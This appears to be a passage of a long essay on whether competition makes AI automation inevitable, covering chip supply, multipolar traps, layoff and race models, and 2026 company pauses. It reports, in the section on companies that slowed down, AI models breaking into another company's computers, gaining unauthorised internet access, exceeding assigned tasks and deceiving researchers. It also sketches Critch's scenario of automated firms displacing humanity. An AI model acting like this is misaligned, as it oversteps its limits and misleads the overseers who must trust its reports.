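| Biological weapons | Small or uncertain | Uncertain | No | Nuclear weapons | One superpower cheated | Over 50 years for most members |
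| CFCs | Small | At once | Yes, in the air | Developed under the ban | Nearly eliminated | Continuing |
| Human cloning | Uncertain | Decades | Partly | Ordinary reproduction | No known case | About 30 years so far |
| Germline editing | Small at first | Decades | Partly | Embryo screening | A few known births | Continuing |
| Geoengineering | Large, but shared | Months to years | Yes, at scale | Slower emission cuts | No large-scale use | About 50 years so far |
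| Highly general AI | Very large | Probably quick | Training perhaps, use hardly | Partial | Open | Open |

Several of these entries are rough judgements, and writers chose most of the cases to make a point, so a count of successes would mean little. The cases still show a pattern. States held back most reliably when a defector would have gained little, gained slowly or shared the gain with everyone. Nuclear weapons are the only case in which many states passed up a large, quick and private gain, and alliances and inspections helped them do so. None of the cases shows states holding back for long from such a gain when rivals could cheat undetected. The prospects for restraint on AI therefore depend heavily on whether others could detect its development.

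### AI and the supply of chips

AI that can do any job would bring large gains. The software could reach offices within months, though robots would take longer to build. AI Impacts expects the owners of such AI to capture its value more easily than the owners of nuclear power could. Narrower AI systems could substitute for it for some purposes, but not across the whole economy. Maas finds that past projects were easier to drop when they took years to produce anything that could be sold, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked them. He finds these features weak or absent in AI.

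Detection is more promising, at least for training. Peter Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a leading model. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Barnett of Mechanize.) Large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and very few firms can make the chips.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share of a market and adding the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, so that market scores 10,000. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, so that market scores about 8,100. Three firms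 supply all the high-bandwidth memory, for a score of 4,174. Use of AI models scores only about 1,150. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply of chips even if they could not get every AI company to agree.

The concentration shows little sign of easing. TSMC's share of the market for chips made to other companies' designs, a broader category than AI chips, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). China is trying to end its dependence on foreign equipment and has begun to produce its own immersion lithography machines, an older type than EUV, according to Levi Li (2026) in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. But James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five machines a year against ASML's 130, and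 reports that China's EUV prototype has yet to make a chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that nobody can now make leading AI chips in a secret factory, because the factory would be too large and complex. The concentration may not last, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that controls based on it will work only for a limited time.

Controls on chips would also be much less effective against AI that already exists. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and the largest openly released models fit in about a terabyte of storage. Peter Barnett notes that if a government deleted a dangerous model, it might be unable to prove to its rivals that no copy remained.

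Better algorithms would weaken controls on training as well. Estimates of how much they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Suppose training a model takes 100,000 chips today. At the slowest rate, developers using the same kind of chip for the same length of time could match it with about 400 chips after five years and 15 after eight. At the fastest rate, they would need about 28 after two years. Peter Barnett concludes that governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Inspectors would find research much harder to monitor than a data centre.

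Being able to detect violations would not be enough to make rivals agree to limits. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy and America would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their weapons until the controls were working. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues draw the lesson that rivals will not think an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could object to chip controls on those grounds, and it could retaliate by restricting exports of gallium, a metal used in some chips. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and in 2024 it banned exports of the metal to the United States, though it later suspended the ban.

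### Preventing a technology and delaying it

While a ban on a technology lasts, nobody can tell whether it has prevented the technology permanently or only delayed it. Bans on human cloning may turn out to have prevented it, or to have delayed it by thirty years or three hundred. Barnett and colleagues rule out only permanent prevention. The historical record gives that claim some support, but it also includes delays of decades.

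A delay of that length is conceivable for AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and that if so, halting chip production might delay such AI by decades. Because algorithms are improving, a delay that long becomes less likely with each year that production continues.

Even if full automation is inevitable, delaying it by a generation could change how it affects people. Most people now in mid-career would retire before machines replaced them. Researchers would have another twenty-five years to study alignment on weaker systems. Voters could also decide who should own the machines while workers could still bargain because employers needed them.

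Biologists achieved something similar with a much shorter delay. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They discussed the risks at Asilomar in California the next year, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines. These prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts. By 1978 scientists had used altered bacteria to make human insulin. The pause delayed the work by about two years at most, and the new industry developed with safety rules already in place.

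Delaying a technology does not always teach people more about it, however. Opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but AI Impacts points out that their opposition is the reason the evidence is missing. A ban on all advanced AI research could likewise stop work that might make AI safer. If a ban covered only large training runs, and companies kept buying chips and improving their algorithms, AI could advance more abruptly once the ban ended than it would have without one, leaving people less time to adjust.

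## How could competition override what people want?

Many bans failed because somebody stood to gain by ignoring them. Allan Dafoe calls his general theory of this pattern "military-economic adaptationism". Tribes, firms and states are free to choose their tools and customs, but some choices leave a group weaker than its neighbours, who may conquer or outgrow it unless it copies what made them strong. Over time, and without anyone having to intend it, most surviving groups come to use the stronger methods, including groups that would have preferred something else.

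In eighteenth-century Poland, any deputy could veto parliament's decisions. Nobles valued the veto as a guarantee of their liberty, and it kept taxes low and the army small. They abolished it in 1791, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806. Many Prussian landowners did not want to free their serfs or arm ordinary people, but the government decreed the end of serfdom in 1807 and introduced general conscription in 1814.

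Dafoe limits the theory to large scales and long periods, since a group can keep an inefficient custom until a rival takes advantage of it. The theory also depends on how intense competition is, which would explain why gun design stagnated in Tokugawa Japan. Where competition is weak, fashion or the interests of a powerful profession may determine which designs spread, so the constructivists' histories of the bicycle can be right about such cases.

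Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested whether rivalry between states affects how fast they adopt technology. They used records of twenty technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, from nearly 160 countries over about two hundred years. New technology usually harms some influential people, and governments often protect them. A government that fears attack or coercion from abroad has more reason to overrule them. As this theory predicts, countries adopted technology faster when power was spread more evenly among states, and the changes in the distribution of power came before the changes in adoption.

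Although the data contain more than 90,000 observations, the evidence is weaker than it looks because all countries share the same distribution of world power in any given year. That leaves only about two hundred yearly values to compare, and trade, wars and ideas changed over the same period. The finding also implies that the pressure to adopt varies. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate that the effect of lobbying is equivalent to half of the observed variation in how technologies spread, so domestic opponents have often slowed a technology down.

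### The multipolar trap

Competition can also produce a result that every competitor dislikes. In a multipolar trap, each competitor does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off. The blogger Scott Alexander popularised the idea in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch".

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so with a thousand farms, none makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month to run, and if every owner runs one, each earns $700. An owner who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra pollution, so he earns $999 while the others drop to $699. Other owners follow him until nobody filters and profits return to zero. All of them would rather have the $700, but without some way to make everyone filter, each gains by switching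 off his own.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how a trap of this kind could remove people from an automated economy. In its scenario, technology companies sell software that can manage a business. Firms that do not use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it, and software and robots replace their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. The automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade increasingly with each other until they form a "production web" that can run without outside inputs. For some time they also sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they do harm. By the time people realise that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms eventually use up the farmland,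 drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

Critch retells the story with the details changed. In one version firms automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the trade, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries either relax theirs or lose importance. The ending is the same each time. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. He concludes that making every AI system safe might not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure itself. (Alexander had described a similar network of firms in 2016 and called it an "ascended economy".)

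However, if each firm's AI did what its shareholders wanted, the shareholders could tell it to stop ruining the water supply. Critch describes the firms' true objectives as opaque parameters left over from training, which sounds more like a failure to align each AI than a result of competition. Without that failure, the story works only if owners keep giving up control in order to compete. A board might begin by reviewing its AI chief executive's major decisions, find that the reviews slow the firm down, and cancel them while wishing that every other board would keep theirs. This probably would not continue until the oxygen ran out, because AI systems that still served their owners would have reason to protect the air those owners need, though they would have less reason to look after people who own nothing.

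### Why firms and states would hand work to AI

The production web depends on managers continuing to hand over work and decisions. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. AI may come to choose investments and suppliers better and faster than managers can, and a firm whose staff had to check every choice would lose business. AI is also far easier to multiply than skilled workers. A surgeon trains for more than a decade, while a firm can copy a trained model for the cost of the computing power, and the copies can work day and night. Investors therefore have reason to prefer businesses that can grow without hiring, and gaps in the regulation of AI strengthen that preference.

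Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to start investing less in human skills before AI can replace those skills. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. Schools kept training them, and almost a decade later American hospitals were short of radiologists. If schools had followed his advice, the shortage would have been worse and hospitals would have had more reason to buy AI, however well it worked. Expecting a job to be automated can therefore make its automation more likely.

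States have similar incentives. A government that kept people in charge of defence and economic planning might lose ground to one that put AI in charge. Rulers may also like AI officials because those they can control will not take bribes, build their own following or refuse an order for reasons of conscience. In culture, the pressure comes from other users, because once much of a society's conversation and entertainment passes through AI, anyone who avoids it loses touch with other people. Kulveit and colleagues think some parts of culture might become impossible to take part in without AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the courts.

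Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, culture and the state, which might be expected to keep each in check, can also do harm. Governments regulate firms and public opinion influences governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. If AI firms grew rich by replacing workers, they could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that helped them replace more.

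Attempts to repair one system can also weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job. People then depend on the government for their income, and it no longer depends on taxing their wages. If instead the government protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more control over the government would limit that power, but it would also make the government more vulnerable to AI's influence on their opinions.

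The tobacco example also supports a more hopeful view. Doctors and campaigners eventually persuaded governments to tax cigarettes and restrict their advertising, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in the early 2020s. This suggests that the connections between the systems can spread repairs as well as harm. But the repair took decades, and it relied on scientists, journalists and voters whose opinions mattered. If AI took over most of their work, people might not have enough influence to do the same again.

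### A model of layoffs

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model the multipolar trap mathematically. In a simplified version of their argument, ten identical firms sell to the same customers, many of whom are their own employees. A firm that replaces a group of staff with AI saves 30. The dismissed workers then spend 50 less on the industry's products, so each of the ten firms loses 5 in sales. Automating therefore gains a firm 30 − 5 = 25, whatever the others do, so they all automate. Each firm then saves 30 but loses 50 in sales, which leaves it 20 worse off than if none had automated. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of 50, so it would keep its staff. But if there were even two firms, both would automate, because each would bear only 25 of the loss it caused, which is less than the 30 it saved.

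In the full model, firms can automate some tasks and not others. A task costs the wage w if a person does it and c if AI does it, so automating it saves s = w − c. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and k measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Workers spend a fraction λ (lambda) of their income on the industry's products, while owners spend nothing on them. Dismissed workers recover a fraction η (eta) of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces demand by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

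With N firms sharing the sales equally, each bears only ℓ/N of the damage from automating one of its tasks. It automates until the saving no longer exceeds that loss plus the difficulty of the next task, which happens when the automated share of its tasks is (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms could choose together, they would count all of the damage and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. The excess is therefore ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, as long as both shares lie between 0 and 1. Suppose AI costs 30% of the wage w, workers spend half their income in the industry, and they recover 30% of their lost pay. Then s is 0.7w and ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × w = 0.35w. In a market with very many firms, each would automate twice as many tasks as would maximize their joint profits.

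The firms in the model foresee all of this, but foresight does not help them, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. More competition makes the problem worse by reducing the share of the damage that each firm bears. Better AI also makes it worse, because if AI produces more per task than a person, each firm also automates to win customers from the others, and when they all do so, none of them gains any. Falling wages can make automation less attractive, but they remove the incentive entirely only if people become almost as cheap as the machines.

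Of the remedies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a tax on each automated task completely removes the excess automation. In the simplified example, a tax of 45 would charge a firm for the damage it does to its nine rivals, so a firm that automated alone would lose 20. A tax on profits does not change the decision, because a firm that keeps 60% of its profits still gains 15 by automating alone. A universal basic income gives people more to live on, but it adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates. Retraining and insurance against lost wages do better, since they restore some of the lost spending. If they reduced the loss from 50 to 25, all ten firms could automate and each would gain 5.

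Giving workers a share of profits would also reduce the excess, but no firm would choose to do it. If workers spent half of each extra dollar in the industry and ten firms shared the sales equally, a firm would get back five cents for every dollar it gave away. Agreements between firms fail for a similar reason. Suppose seven of the ten firms promised not to automate and the other three went ahead. The seven would each lose 15 rather than 20, but any one of them could still gain 25 by breaking its promise. Firms also cannot easily tell how many tasks a rival has automated, whereas a tax office can demand payroll records.

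This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Few people spend half their income on the products of the industry that employs them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that modelling a single industry understates the problem, because dismissed workers cut their spending everywhere. But a model of the whole economy has to include every other source of demand. When owners spend some of their profits in the industry, the excess shrinks but usually does not disappear. The model leaves out investment, such as the construction of data centres, and central banks, which can lower interest rates when spending falls.

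The model also counts losses only in money. In the basic version, firms produce the same quantity of goods however many people they dismiss, so weaker demand lowers prices and anyone who still has an income can buy more. When discussing more productive AI, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure leaves out part of the benefit of cheaper goods. They present the trap as a possible weakness of the economy, not something already happening. If it were happening on a large scale, profits should fall while firms laid off large numbers of people. The model is good evidence that firms could automate more than even their owners would want, but it provides little evidence about how likely this is.

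### When the mechanism fails

Alexander lists several things that keep traps from destroying everything people value. Competitors may have resources to spare, or physical limits may stop them from going further, as when a slave owner cannot work people around the clock without losing their labour. Firms also have to please their customers, and people can sometimes coordinate. He fears that technology will weaken most of these protections. AI that never tires, for example, would remove the physical limit that the slave owner faces.

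A firm with a secure monopoly has resources to spare and bears all the lost sales it causes, so its managers can choose to keep staff or give money away. AI may make such firms more common. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that firms stay limited in size because people have their own aims and lose information when they pass work to each other. In their worked example, the most productive firm has 1.75/(1 − y) − 1 workers, where y measures how well the workers coordinate. Human specialists score 0.75, so the most productive size is 6 workers. With AI that scores 0.99, it would be 174. At a score of 1, a larger firm would always be more productive, so one giant firm could replace many small ones.

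These are scenarios from a model, not forecasts, and Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87% of their tasks. Even a giant firm would still face competitive pressure. In their model it only breaks even, because a competitor could enter and take its place, so a firm needs protection from new rivals before it can afford to be generous.

Customers can resist automation if they care how a firm makes its product and can tell the difference. Concertgoers can see whether a person is playing the violin, but few people know whether a person or a program prepared their tax return. Customers also need money to spend, which they may lack if they have lost their jobs. Enforceable agreements apply more widely. A lake authority that could fine anyone who switched off a filter would let all thousand farms keep their $700. A government can enforce such agreements among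 firms by law, but no authority can reliably do so among states, which have to rely on inspections, trade restrictions and threats.

A state with only weak rivals can do without an agreement because it can lose part of its lead and still stay ahead. This fits Milner and Solstad's finding that adoption slows when power is concentrated. The extreme case is a singleton, which is a single human or AI decision-maker strong enough to end competition at the highest level. Alexander hopes a benevolent superintelligence could fill this role. A singleton would free people from the multipolar trap, but their future would then depend on what it wanted.

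### Adoption and who benefits

Competition can force everyone to adopt a technology without determining who gains from it. From the late 1950s, shipping containers allowed ports to load a ship with far fewer dockers. The dockers' union in London refused to handle containers at the new Tilbury terminal from 1968 to 1970, and ships took them to Felixstowe and continental ports instead. The union on the American West Coast had agreed in 1960 to let employers mechanise in return for their paying about $5 million a year into a fund for guaranteed wages and early retirement. The American dockers could bargain for this share of the savings, despite competition between ports, because nobody could yet load a ship without them.

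Under full automation, people would have to get their share another way, such as through taxes or by owning the machines. Competition could interfere with this too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that if only one country taxed automation, firms might move the work abroad, so governments would need to act together or apply the tax to imports as well.

How strongly competition overrides people's wish to be supported depends on how much that support costs. Suppose two groups of AI firms start with equal capital. One reinvests everything and grows by 20% a year, while the other gives 1% of its capital to people each year and grows by 19%. After fifty years the first group is about one and a half times as large as the second, which still owns about 40% of the total. If giving reduced the second group's growth to 10%, the first group would be more than 75 times as large. Competition therefore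 shrinks the generous group's share quickly when giving is expensive, but very slowly when it is cheap. In an economy that had grown many times over, supporting everyone might be cheap, but someone who controls the wealth would still have to choose to do it.

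## Does competition already override the intentions of AI developers and governments?

If competition overrides what people want, AI companies and governments that wish to slow down should find that they cannot, or should lose ground when they do. During 2026 the heads of several leading companies said they wished to slow down, so the recent record is a partial test of the determinist argument, though two years cannot settle a theory about decades. If a president does not slow AI down, that supports the argument only if he wanted to. A company that holds back a product because customers would dislike it is following its incentives, so its restraint does not count against the argument.

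### A model of the race

"Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition affects the caution of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

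Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader, whose safety level is s, is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its safety just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity between the teams. It therefore stays back as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader's safety can be no higher than this limit if it is to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, it can raise its safety to 0.4, and if e is 0.2, it can be completely safe.

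Adding rivals makes the race more dangerous because it tends to shrink the leader's advantage. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1), or a third for two teams and a sixth for five. With complete enmity, the average chance of disaster therefore rises from 67% to 83%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. AI companies learn much about each other from public benchmarks, often on the day a model comes out.

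### Companies that slowed down

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the leader's rule in the race model, where a team can slow down for safety only as far as its lead allows. The change is also the best evidence for determinism in these two years, because Anthropic had wanted the stricter rule and gave competitors' progress as one consideration in abandoning it. However, Anthropic had never publicly paused under the old promise, so the change shows more about what the company was willing to commit to than about what it did.

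OpenAI and Anthropic both acted more cautiously later in the year. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. Neither company fell visibly behind. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra two days later. On 7 September, Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many benchmarks into one index, scored both models at 53. But the two companies had slowed down at about the same time, so the episode is weak evidence of what happens to a company that slows down alone.

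OpenAI did stop alone in September, after another of its models gained limited access to the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company halted training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. During the pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 on the same index, and Google announced a new model. Rivals therefore moved ahead, but they must have done most of the work on those models before OpenAI stopped.

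At the end of September OpenAI also gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant to work much better without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers in internal tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company claimed that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If so, OpenAI lost some weeks of sales by shelving the earlier model but stayed among the leaders. By then OpenAI had put off its stock market listing until 2027 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than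 the $1.4 trillion it had reportedly sought in September. Bloomberg does not link either change to the pauses.

The cancellation is evidence against the crude view that competition forces companies to sell their strongest model. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI put safety above profit. Businesses do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a company that cared only about money might have made the same decision.

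Anthropic then delayed training its next frontier model. On 30 November it announced that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic may extend it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay does not affect the models now on sale, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It says no incident prompted the delay.

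Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's price is weak evidence, especially as the rise may also have reflected rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. But if investors reward caution, competition can favour it. The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that caution only slows a team down.

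In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a strategy of using competition to spread responsible practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that a company at the front accelerates the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into both races, and that even the best current practice is far from good enough. Amodei's strategy also challenges determinism less than it appears to, because although he writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build AI, he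 relies on competition for staff and customers to spread the good choices.

The waiting periods in Amodei's plan give a rough idea of how strong the competitive pressure is. He wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own, less than a quarter of the minimum he proposes. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. A short trial may simply be a sensible way to begin, but the gap is also what one would expect from a company in a multipolar trap, which can do only part of what it would like everyone to do.

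The race model predicts that closely matched rivals will take few precautions, yet OpenAI and Anthropic were closely matched and both paused, though for weeks rather than years. A defender of the model could say that they used up what little lead they had, or that their enmity is low. Since nobody can measure Δ or e for real companies, almost any short pause is consistent with the model. The model also describes a single race that one team wins outright. Real companies release a model every few months and can recover from a bad quarter, so a little caution puts them at much less of a disadvantage. The race model would be a better guide if one company came to believe that the next AI model would decide everything.

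No company has yet given up a large, lasting advantage for safety or suffered a large, lasting loss because it paused. Either event would be much stronger evidence on this question than anything that has happened so far.

### Companies that asked for limits

In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and several chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). They were asking for the means to slow down later, but they did not promise to slow down themselves and gave up little by signing.

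The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed the letter, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. A determinist could reply that an owner on the polluted lake described earlier may sincerely want a rule requiring everyone to run a filter and still keep his own off until the rule takes effect. But a company that did not want regulation could sign the same letter for good publicity. Critics also suspected the companies of seeking regulations that only large firms could afford to follow, and the letter is consistent with all three explanations.

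In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models' capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry had no need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. In November, Alexandr Wang, who as Meta's chief AI officer runs one of the laboratories on what he called the "default path", urged researchers to leave that path and warned against a "handover" of society to AI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

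The companies did act on one of Amodei's proposals. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Anthropic has since started working with outside evaluators. Thezvi welcomes this but says the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Competition seems to have weakened this reform but did not prevent it.

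### What governments did

The European Union had the most regulation to roll back, because it had already passed a comprehensive AI law. Companies that use AI for purposes the law classes as high-risk, such as hiring or credit decisions, were due to meet most of their new duties from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, arguing that the necessary technical standards were late and that simpler rules would help European firms compete. The delay took effect in July 2026, the National Law Review reported, moving the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The concern about competitiveness supports the determinist's case. But the EU postponed the duties rather than repealing them, and in the same package it banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. The postponed duties would also have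 done little to slow the training of leading models, since they mainly concern how companies use AI.

US President Trump has called superintelligence "almost completely good" and said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. Rivalry with China may well have helped to form this view, but it does not appear to be stopping him from ordering a slowdown that he wants. His refusal fits the determinist prediction that governments will not slow AI down, but it does not show that they are unable to.

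American legislators have sometimes resisted competitive pressure. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That September, during an intense race to develop AI, California adopted SB 53, which legally requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. But complying takes developers little time, and thezvi observes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the law while keeping a separate safety policy for its own use.

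On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee read the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* adds that the signers already did most of these things, and that some had been demanding binding federal oversight that same month. It suggests that they hope their own practices will become law and burden smaller competitors.

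On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that the companies would set up the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord does not require any company to give up a model or a month of training. Nobody has yet tried to use it to restrain a race, so it is a poor test of whether governments can. The White House has also formed a "Super Intelligence Force", named after the term Trump has told officials to use for AI. The force's report on risks and opportunities is due within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

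Agreement is hardest between states. In September the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the American aims for the talks in Shenzhen included preventing misunderstandings and sharing good practice in testing advanced models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement after the meeting included this, and neither country accepted a limit on what it may build.

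A determinist would expect rivals to talk about accidents, since both gain from avoiding them and neither loses ground. The dialogue is therefore consistent with determinism, but also with the view that states can cooperate. Rivalry between states explains the chip trade less well. The American government restricts China's access to advanced chips but has licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 processors, which a state concerned only with staying ahead would be unlikely to do. Commercial interests, which sometimes conflict with military ones, are a more likely explanation.

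### Do firms that do without AI fall behind?

Step 2 of the determinist argument, that everyone will adopt the technology, concerns ordinary firms as well as AI companies. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they used AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would take almost five more years to reach 50%. New technologies often spread faster after a slow start, so this projection is not a reliable forecast. But nearly four in five firms say they do not use AI at all, so the pressure to adopt it cannot yet be very strong in most of the economy.

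In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were putting AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) into wide use, up from 27% a year before. Yet the share of respondents who saw any effect of AI on operating profit was no higher than a year earlier, at 37%.

These profit figures cannot show whether firms without AI are losing. Suppose every shop in a town sells an item for $105 that costs it $100, and AI then cuts the cost to $90. If all but one of the shops adopt AI and compete the price down to $95, the adopters still earn $5 per sale. A survey of the adopters would find that AI had no effect on profit, even though the remaining shop would lose $5 per sale. A better test would compare the sales and survival of similar firms with and without AI, and account for well-run firms tending to adopt new tools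 first.

Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo made this kind of comparison for industrial robots, using data on 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters became more productive and took on more workers, but their competitors shrank, and total employment in the industries fell. This is good evidence that step 2 can work as determinists describe once a machine lowers costs. The Census Bureau and McKinsey figures do not show that AI has reached that point in most businesses.

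Slow adoption of AI would not refute technological determinism either. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories gained little from electric motors until about forty years after the first power stations opened, because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam engine. Firms may likewise have to reorganise their work before AI saves them much money. That would give governments time to prepare, though the reorganising may take much less than forty years if AI agents can do some of it.

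### How competent are developers and governments now?

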